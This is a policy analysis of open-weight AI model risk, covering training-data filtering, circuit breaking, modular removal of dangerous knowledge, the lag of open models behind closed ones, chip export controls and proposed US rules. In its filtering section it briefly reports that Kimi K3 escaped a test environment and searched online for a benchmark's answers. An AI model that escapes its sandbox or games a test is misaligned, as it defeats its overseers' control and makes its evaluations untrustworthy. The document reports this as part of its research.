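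Their filter first searches documents for technical terms such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small language model, which the team trained on expert-labelled examples, then classifies the rest as keep or discard. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skips the second step and discards every document the search flags, about 8% of the total.

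The team tested the models on harmless questions that overlap with what a weapon-maker would need to know. A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model is never shown the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

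The team then tried to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Filtering resisted this training more than ten times as well as the best earlier safeguards, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it, and the filtered models did well when the test included a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool could find such passages on the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model would add little. That is a fair answer for a single fact, but a weaker one for a long project in which the model combines many papers and spots mistakes.

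Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose training data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and found no clear difference in biological ability. One possible reason is that important facts appear in many documents, so half the documents still contain most of the facts.

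Adding falsehoods didn't help either. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite biology papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology taught them enough vocabulary to guess well.

Filtering most hurts people who need the removed material. One topic in the biology test is viral vectors, the altered viruses that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. A model trained without information about them is safer but less useful to a gene therapist. Outsiders can't tell how well commercial developers balance safety against usefulness. In 2025 several said they filtered their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed or how well the removal worked.

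### Training that resists later changes

A developer can also train a model on unfiltered data and then make the dangerous knowledge hard to use. Circuit breaking, the best-known method, trains the model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful text while leaving its processing of ordinary text alone. A stronger version alters the model's internal signals during training to provoke harmful behaviour, then trains the model not to produce it.

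In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering as long as nobody modified the model, and did equally little damage to general ability. But it quickly stopped working when the team trained the model further on harmless text, so a company could remove the safeguard by accident while adapting the model to its own documents.

The team left out another method, TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering. TAR takes a lot of computing power, and earlier studies had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

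Circuit breaking may be most useful as an addition to filtering, whose main weakness is that a model can still use dangerous information supplied to it. Models with both defences often failed to use such information. But no combination of defences worked when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the information.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. If a biosecurity laboratory needs a model that knows advanced virology and nobody else should have one, the developer has to train two models. Modular training aims to produce both versions in one training run.

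The method grew out of *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, who let each training example change only a chosen part of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) sets out a version with three steps:

1. While the model trains on dangerous text, the developer blocks any change to its general weights, so the knowledge goes into a separate part.
2. While it trains on ordinary text, the developer switches that part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
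3. After training, the developer deletes the separate part.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, developed the idea further. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. The main experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code.

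Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of a subject nearly as well as never training on it, and the model still performed almost as well on general text. The removal also resisted malicious retraining. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ possible models.

Roland and colleagues score each model by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in training. A score of 0.4 on virology would mean that the model predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary one did 40% of the way through its training. Deleting the virology module left larger models with lower scores than smaller ones, over a range of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which is encouraging. But the larger models still had more virology knowledge in absolute terms. Attackers benefit from absolute ability, so a very large model could have a low score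 and still be dangerous.

A developer could use GRAM to publish a model without its virology module and offer the complete version only to vetted laboratories. The published model would be about as safe as a filtered one, and the developer would avoid paying for a second training run. However, the developer would have to guard the module, because anyone who obtained a copy could add it back to the published model.

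GRAM may also work better than filtering with imperfectly labelled data. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, GRAM kept the sensitive subjects out of the general weights better than filtering did, because unlabelled virology text still mostly changed the virology module. Anthropic has not used the method in its commercial models, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions.

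A newer method could suit the large Chinese models. Kimi K3, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge that such a model already has into new experts, which the developer can then remove. During this training, only the new experts learn from hazardous text, while the original ones learn from ordinary text and their hazardous knowledge should fade from lack of use. Developers would not have to retrain the model from scratch, but the parts that all the experts share stay unchanged, so any hazardous knowledge there might survive.

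### Testing and delay before release

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained private versions to be as dangerous as it could make them. It assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least $1 million of computing power. This was a far harder test than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where the attack took two chips about 17 hours, or perhaps $100 of rented computing.

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that attackers could not train the model to the danger level the company calls "High", and that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. On biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, a modified version of the model did about as well as OpenAI's o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.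 In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints.

Those answers supported releasing gpt-oss, but they soon became outdated as a guide to other models. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed an attack from start to finish on the British and American institutes' simulated network. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

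Thinking Machines followed a similar process for its Inkling models in July 2026, with its own worst-case training study and tests by four outside organisations. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It wants developers to choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports at each stage and, as defences improve, to reconsider models they have held back.

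Z.AI relied more on delay, using the two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Axios reports, however, that the company admitted it could not control what people did with the model afterwards. Any repairs that security partners made in that time will probably outlast the safeguards. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

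### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October Moonshot went further and changed the model itself. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later practice stage. It removed both from the version it planned to publish, but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

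Moonshot then gave its models recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint. To solve a task, a model had to run code of its choice on the target within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
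| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Further training had raised the score by about 57 points, and the removal lowered it by fewer than ten. The removal makes almost no difference to an attacker with three flaws to try. If the three results are independent, that attacker would succeed with at least one flaw about 99.3% of the time using the released model and 99.9% using the version without the removal.

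The case for the removal is stronger when judged by marginal risk. Moonshot said it did not want open weights to push the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The removal also lowered the model's score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it. Attackers already had the DeepSeek model, and the person who broke into the Korean banks mainly used it, so by this measure K3.1 Pro added little to what they could already do.

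Removal might achieve more than this experiment shows. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. The best model also scores 90.5% on the test, which leaves little room to measure differences, and harder tasks might show a wider gap. However, the comparison doesn't measure how easily someone could train the lost skill back in.

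### Why biology and hacking differ

Removing hacking material from a model's training data has a limited effect because much of hacking is programming. To repair a program that writes past the end of a memory buffer, a model has to understand the same mistake that an attacker would exploit. A developer can leave out every article about hacking but can't leave out debugging without making the model much less useful to programmers.

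OpenAI's tests fit this explanation. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, the cause was usually a general weakness, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon. Training it specifically on hacking barely helped. Practice on long programming tasks could correct all of these weaknesses without any hacking exercises.

GLM-5.3 is less clear evidence. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the model's hacking ability as "emergent" and says it grew faster than the company expected, but Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Z.AI may not have expected that training to improve the model's ability to exploit them as much as it did.

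This is also a reason for caution about GRAM's cybersecurity module. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text about cybersecurity, not whether they could break into a computer. A model that is strong at programming could still be good at hacking without the module.

Some biological knowledge is easier to separate from general ability. Nobody can work out by reasoning alone which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment. Relatively few documents report the result, and most users would never notice if a model had not read them. But general skill matters in biology too, since a model that is good at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures could help with a dangerous virus as well as a harmless one. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* test factual knowledge and don't measure that kind of help.

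Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data also doesn't correct bad behaviour. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked online for a benchmark's answers, and filtering out virology papers would not have prevented that.

Filtering therefore looks most useful for biology, where the possible harm is also greatest, but it would have to work extremely well. In the earlier example, a release saved $50 million a year in damage from hacking and added $3 billion a year in expected harm from pandemics. A filter that removed 90% of the added pandemic risk would still leave $300 million a year in expected harm, six times the saving. For the release to break even, the filter would have to remove more than 98% of the added risk, and no existing test could confirm that it had.

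## Whether one country's limits change what anyone can download

If no filter can make a model safe enough to publish, its developer can still keep the weights private. The usual objection is that this achieves nothing, because a rival will publish an equally capable model. Opponents of American limits use this argument to defend releases by American developers. A Just Security article predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. People who want tighter controls on China often make the same prediction, but conclude that the United States should make it harder for China to build such models.

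Both conclusions need three premises:

1. The rival can build a model as capable as the one the developer is holding back.
2. The rival will publish the weights.
3. It will do so soon enough that waiting achieves little.

The third premise is a matter of degree, because restraint is almost pointless if a rival publishes a week later but leaves time for many repairs if the rival takes two years.

The argument can also be circular. If an American company publishes its weights because it expects a Chinese company to, and the Chinese company reasons the same way, the weights come out, though perhaps neither would have published otherwise. The argument is safest when the rival has already released an equally good model, because it then doesn't depend on predicting what the rival will do.

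### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually estimate how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that did as well and counting the time between the two.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On the networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The institute therefore put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December 2026, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out.

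CAISI (2026) also tested GLM-5.2 in July and compared its general ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Like its British counterpart, it judged the model's hacking ability to be close to Opus 4.6's.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. On its hacking version, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 (March) and GPT-5.5 at 162 (April), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates for other abilities.

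The most recent general figures are from the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026), whose *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best Chinese open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323, a score Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

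| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
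| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best Chinese model | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American model | About 6 months |

#### Why the estimates differ

Some of the difference comes from the end date researchers use. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared since. Epoch got its estimate of 6 to 7 months by counting back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been available for more than a month. UK AISI counts from one model's release to the other's, which gives a shorter lag for the same pair.

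The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune models for a public test, or train them on web pages that happen to contain its answers, so private tests probably better show how a model handles new problems.

UK AISI found a longer lag on its simulated networks than on its short tasks, but treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls halfway through an attack lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long job.

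A model can also be much further behind in one ability than in another. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's general measure, but it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in the British and American government tests. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attack code, so a developer that trains on Claude's answers would get very few examples of such code. Distillation may explain Kimi K3's results, but it doesn't fit GLM-5.2, which CAISI placed closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

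#### What a month of lag is worth

How much less an open model can do depends on how fast models are improving, as well as on its lag in months. The evaluator METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours for the best public models. If open models follow the same curve, one that is three months behind can manage tasks of about 15 hours, and one that is six months behind about 8.5 hours.

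The same lag means a bigger difference in ability when frontier models improve faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months from earlier METR data, in which closed models doubled their task length every 5.5 months. At that pace, closed models could do tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long.

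Open models also tend to be cheaper to use. UK AISI paid about $85 for one long attempt at its simulated network with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimates that the same attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker who waits a few months for a comparable open model pays less and can use it privately.

### What each country's restraint would change

People who want the most capable open model can download whichever one is furthest ahead. The shortest lag therefore decides what is available. With $L_C$ for the lag of the best Chinese open model and $L_A$ for the best American one, the lag that matters is

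$$L = \min(L_C, L_A).$$

Raschka's figures for December give $L_C = 3$ months and $L_A = 6$ months.

| Who keeps publishing | Lag of the best downloadable model |
|---|---|
| Both countries | 3 months |
| Only China | 3 months |
| Only the United States | 6 months |

Downloadable models would remain three months behind closed ones if American developers stopped publishing, but would fall six months behind if Chinese developers stopped. Even a complete Chinese halt would therefore delay attackers' access to each new ability by about three months, but would not prevent it permanently. The delay is nearly four months using the lags on the day each model came out, which were 64 and 175 days.

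This is a strong argument against a purely American limit on models like Ergo, but it is much weaker against limiting an American model that would take the lead among open-weight models. If a developer in the United States were about to publish a model one month behind the frontier, waiting would keep the lag at three months instead of one. American restraint would also have counted for more in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind the frontier. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was 130 days behind.

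A limit that applied only to models more capable than anything already available would allow for this. It would exempt Ergo and cover the model that was one month behind.

#### What the example leaves out

The calculation covers only the most capable model anyone can get, and people also care about other things. If American developers stopped publishing, hackers would have the same choice as before, but a hospital that wanted to run an American model on its own servers would lose that option. The influence that Just Security expects to come from widely used models would also go to China, whether the lag was three months or six.

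The formula also treats the two lags as independent, but developers in each country learn from the other's releases, as DeepSeek did from Llama and Thinking Machines did from a Moonshot model. If China stopped publishing, American developers would lose some of that help, and their open models might fall seven or eight months behind instead of six.

Volunteers also add to what people can download. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compared official open models with versions that other people had trained further. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the official release on standard tests, and the advantage was largest for small models. Measuring the lag on release day therefore somewhat understates what people can eventually do with the weights.

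A general index also doesn't rank models by danger. A country could have the second-best open model overall and the best one for hacking. Its restraint would then matter more than Raschka's figures suggest. And the table covers only two countries. If both stopped releasing open models, the lag would depend on whoever came next, perhaps Mistral in France.

### Whether the rival will publish

Chinese developers have kept publishing strong models, but their government has drafted export controls that could slow future releases, and companies such as Alibaba have sometimes kept their best model closed. A company that can build a frontier model still needs a reason to release it openly, and in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert describes the long-term future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability.

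Z.AI also delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay this way. The delay makes little difference to the lag, but it is evidence that Chinese developers won't always publish whatever they can build as soon as they can.

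Moonshot has gone further, saying that its open-weight releases should not extend hacking ability beyond that of the best closed models. As Maier points out, the company's evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro meets this standard comes from its own private test, which outsiders can't check. But UK AISI's December result supports the claim, since K3.1 Pro only matched a closed model from June.

If Moonshot sticks to this principle, what it publishes will depend partly on what American companies have already released, so if they slowed down, Moonshot's open models would slow down too. An American company could not justify publishing a frontier model by saying that Moonshot was about to do the same, because Moonshot says it won't go first.

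The principle still leaves a safety gap, because a closed model with working safeguards gives attackers little help no matter how long it has been on sale.

### Whether chip controls lengthen the lag

Chinese restraint would help, but the United States can't order it. It can try to make the first premise false by denying China the chips to build the model. Amodei argues in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips. He repeated his call for restrictions in September, and Chinese state media replied that he was protecting his business (People's Daily Online, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but that doesn't show whether the controls work.

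Amodei's claim is about who leads. The evidence is weaker for the separate claim that controls also make open models lag further behind closed ones.

#### Supply

According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The amount added worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power is a little over two years behind, which is close to what DeepSeek's founder told investors in May.

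Yet the best Chinese open models are only three to seven months behind on most measures. Chinese developers must be making up most of the difference in other ways, including more efficient training, learning from published work and distillation.

China also has sources of chips that the export controls don't fully block. A US House committee has accused DeepSeek of evading the controls, and the extent of smuggling is hard to measure. Chinese factories make substitutes, and a company can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it can buy and power enough.

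#### Efficiency

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how many it used.

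That is a lot of computing, but a large Chinese company could probably manage it. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second during training. About 30,000 of them would reach $10^{26}$ operations in a little over three months:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{30{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 96 \text{ days}.$$

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a version that Nvidia made for China to comply with earlier American rules.

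However, Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, most of which fail, so the final training run is only part of the cost. A company that already knows which method works can skip most of the failed experiments. This would explain how Chinese developers stay close with so few chips, and suggests why they would struggle to get ahead, since the leader has nobody to copy.

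Kaplan's account therefore fits Amodei's claim fairly well, but it gives much less reason to expect that tighter chip controls would lengthen the lag from three months to a year.

#### Openness as a response to the controls

Chip controls may encourage the open releases that people worry about, since a shortage of chips is one reason for Chinese startups to let other companies run their models. The controls would then make it harder for China to build a frontier model, but would also make a Chinese company more likely to release the weights of one.

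Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this on GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted forks, the personal copies people make of a project to change it. Around major American policy decisions, forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The response was strongest when the decision restricted advanced chips. After the October 2022 chip controls, Chinese research also shifted towards compressing models and running them cheaply.

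The difference is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms, at about one extra fork per project every seven weeks. It also doesn't prove that the controls caused the change. Both governments were encouraging open-source AI before the controls began, and forks measure interest in open models, not companies' decisions to publish them. Chinese companies had other reasons to publish, such as the fame that R1 brought DeepSeek.

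#### What the lag has done under the controls

If chip controls were steadily lengthening the lag, it should have grown since 2022 as they tightened. Epoch's estimate of the overall lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while UK AISI's estimate for hacking fell. Neither trend shows whether the controls have lengthened the lag, because nobody can observe whether Chinese developers would still be behind American ones, level with them or ahead if they could buy any chip.

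Just Security takes the middle view that export controls may gain some time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. For open weights, the time gained is probably modest. Amodei's fear of an authoritarian government having the strongest models is a better justification for export controls.

### What defenders can do with a few months

A restriction that delays access by months can be useful even if it eventually fails. The trusted defenders whom Fasano and colleagues describe found their 10,000 vulnerabilities in the months before GLM-5.3 arrived. Some people think such a delay isn't worth having. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks, which Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took as a sign that governments no longer expect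 to keep powerful hacking models away from criminals.

The benefit of an extra three months depends on how fast an organisation works. Suppose repairs take $T$ months on average and an unfinished repair is equally likely to be completed in any given week. The share of repairs completed after $t$ months is then $1 - e^{-t/T}$.

| Average time for a repair | Complete after 3 months | Complete after 6 months |
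|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% | 99.8% |
| 6 months | 39% | 63% |
| 2 years | 12% | 22% |

The longer lag helps the middle group most, because fast organisations have nearly finished by the third month and most slow ones are still exposed after the sixth. For biology, even six months is very little time.

Defenders can also waste the time they have by publishing a fix before they deliver it. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that were already visible in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. One attack was a website that could take files from any visitor's computer. Against a model like this, a developer needs to deliver a fix at nearly the same time as it publishes the code.

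Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attack still takes more than a working exploit, because someone has to set up a website and get people to visit it. Earlier in October, Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open model in April, because little seemed to have changed in the month since GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious disclosures followed, including flaws in the programming platform GitLab, and some people called it "Black October". Lambert largely stands by the earlier view but is now nervous about it.

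The calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos had been released with open weights in April, because defenders had spent the months in between looking for flaws. If that delay helped, one would expect less harm after the later release.

American companies can give defenders more time without China's agreement by giving them early access to new models. Raschka counts the lag from a closed model's public release, so early access would add to it. If defenders got a model two months before its general release, a three-month lag would become a five-month head start. In the middle row of the table, 57% of repairs would then be complete when the open version arrived, up from 39% without early access. A complete halt to Chinese releases would raise the figure to 63%. Holding back the general release would also mean that Chinese developers start distilling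 the model later.

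## What the proposed rules would do

A company can give defenders early access to its models on its own, but most other proposals require government action and differ in whom they burden. Testing rules bind developers before they release a model. Entity List designations, procurement bans and disclosure rules target Chinese models that people can already download, so the burden falls mainly on American companies. Other proposals offer American developers money or legal protection if they publish more.

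### American policy so far

Under both Biden and Trump, the federal government has considered restricting open weights but has not done so. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule on model weights that exempted open ones. As the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open one. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. That makes sense for protecting secrets, since guarding what anyone can download is pointless, but it does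 nothing to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. The government isn't enforcing the control, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

Michael Kratsios of the White House science office publicly opposed a ban in August 2025, as Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports. But Axios found that officials considered four measures against Chinese models that year:

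- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged companies from using the models.
- The White House considered an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules based on its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

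Colleagues who worried about innovation stopped all four. The NSA and two other agencies partly revived the advisory in September 2026 by publishing their warning about distillation.

The June 2026 export order against Anthropic targeted closed models instead, on weaker legal ground. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, notes that the order treated remote use of a model as an export, although the Commerce Department had consistently said that remote access to cloud software was not one. The order restricted a service whose weights never left the country, even though the government exempted open weights, which do cross borders.

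The White House's August framework also says that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release, and it invites companies to submit closed models for review, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The wording is less clear about open models that haven't been released yet. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders can't determine what the framework covers, because the White House hasn't published it. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", since it depends on developers wanting to cooperate with Washington.

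California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress by passing laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)). California's 2025 law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold, so a rule based on computing power can miss some of the most capable models.

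### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Danger it addresses | How it would work in practice | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release | Developers of the most capable models | Misuse and loss of control | A regulator blocks unsafe releases | Amodei, OpenAI, MacCarthy |
| Release in stages by risk | The same developers | Misuse | Voluntary so far | Tse and colleagues |
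| Entity List designation | Companies that export to the listed developer | Copying of American models, help to China's military | Licences, and penalties for breaking export law | Officials who want a harder line on China |
| Liability for hosting firms | American cloud companies | Hidden behaviour and data leaks | Victims sue after a breach | Some White House officials in 2025 |
| Procurement bans | Federal agencies and contractors | Spying, hidden behaviour, dependence | Violators lose contracts | The House chairmen |
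| Disclosure of Chinese models | American companies that use them | Dependence | Customers and politicians apply pressure | Some administration officials |
| Antitrust safe harbour for American open models | Only developers that claim it | Dependence on Chinese models | Developers that break the terms lose protection | Manhattan Institute |
| Public funding for American open models | Only developers that take the money | Dependence on Chinese models | The government withholds payment | The House chairmen, the industry letter's signatories, Hedlin |

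Of the proposed rules, only testing and staged release could keep attackers from gaining a dangerous ability. The other six concern who supplies models to law-abiding people.

### Testing and the power to block a release

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government stop the release of AI models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers of the most advanced models would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent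 Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

The senators disagreed over who should run the tests, and their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies opposed overriding state laws. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

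Three other members of Congress, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, then published an outline of AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), and a draft of their SAFE AI Act followed about two weeks later. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. The other two main bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would leave testing to independent organisations, according to Hashim and colleagues.

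Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version of FRONTIER, which was meant to replace differing state rules with one national standard. The revised version, like the other two bills, lets stronger state laws stand, but it has no binding federal safety standards.

The power to block a model is most useful before release. The developer of a closed model can switch it off after release, as Anthropic did with Fable when the government barred foreigners from using it and the company couldn't tell which users were foreign. With an open model, the government has to act before the weights are uploaded. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months to start, about six times the current lag between the best closed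 and open models.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let the government block a model over biological weapons, cyberattacks or the model's escape from its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times. A developer that publishes weights gives up control deliberately, so the law should make clear whether publication alone counts as an escape. If it does, the government might have grounds to block almost any highly capable open model.

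A regulator with this power could also make staged release compulsory. It might let the developer offer a model through its website but forbid it to publish the weights, then reconsider once hospitals and software companies had made their repairs. Z.AI voluntarily did a short version of this with GLM-5.3. Deciding when to end the wait would be difficult. If the regulator needed proof that every slow organisation had finished its repairs, the developer could wait years.

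#### Free speech

American courts might treat some of these rules as censorship. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because nobody can read them the way programmers read source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

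When a government licenses speech, courts usually expect clear standards, a quick decision and a prompt chance to appeal. A testing law with a deadline for decisions and a right to go to court would be easier to defend than one that let officials delay a release indefinitely. It would also address some of developers' worries about unpredictable rules.

#### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed by then. Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. The bill will need more than one Republican supporter, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and the president can veto whatever passes.

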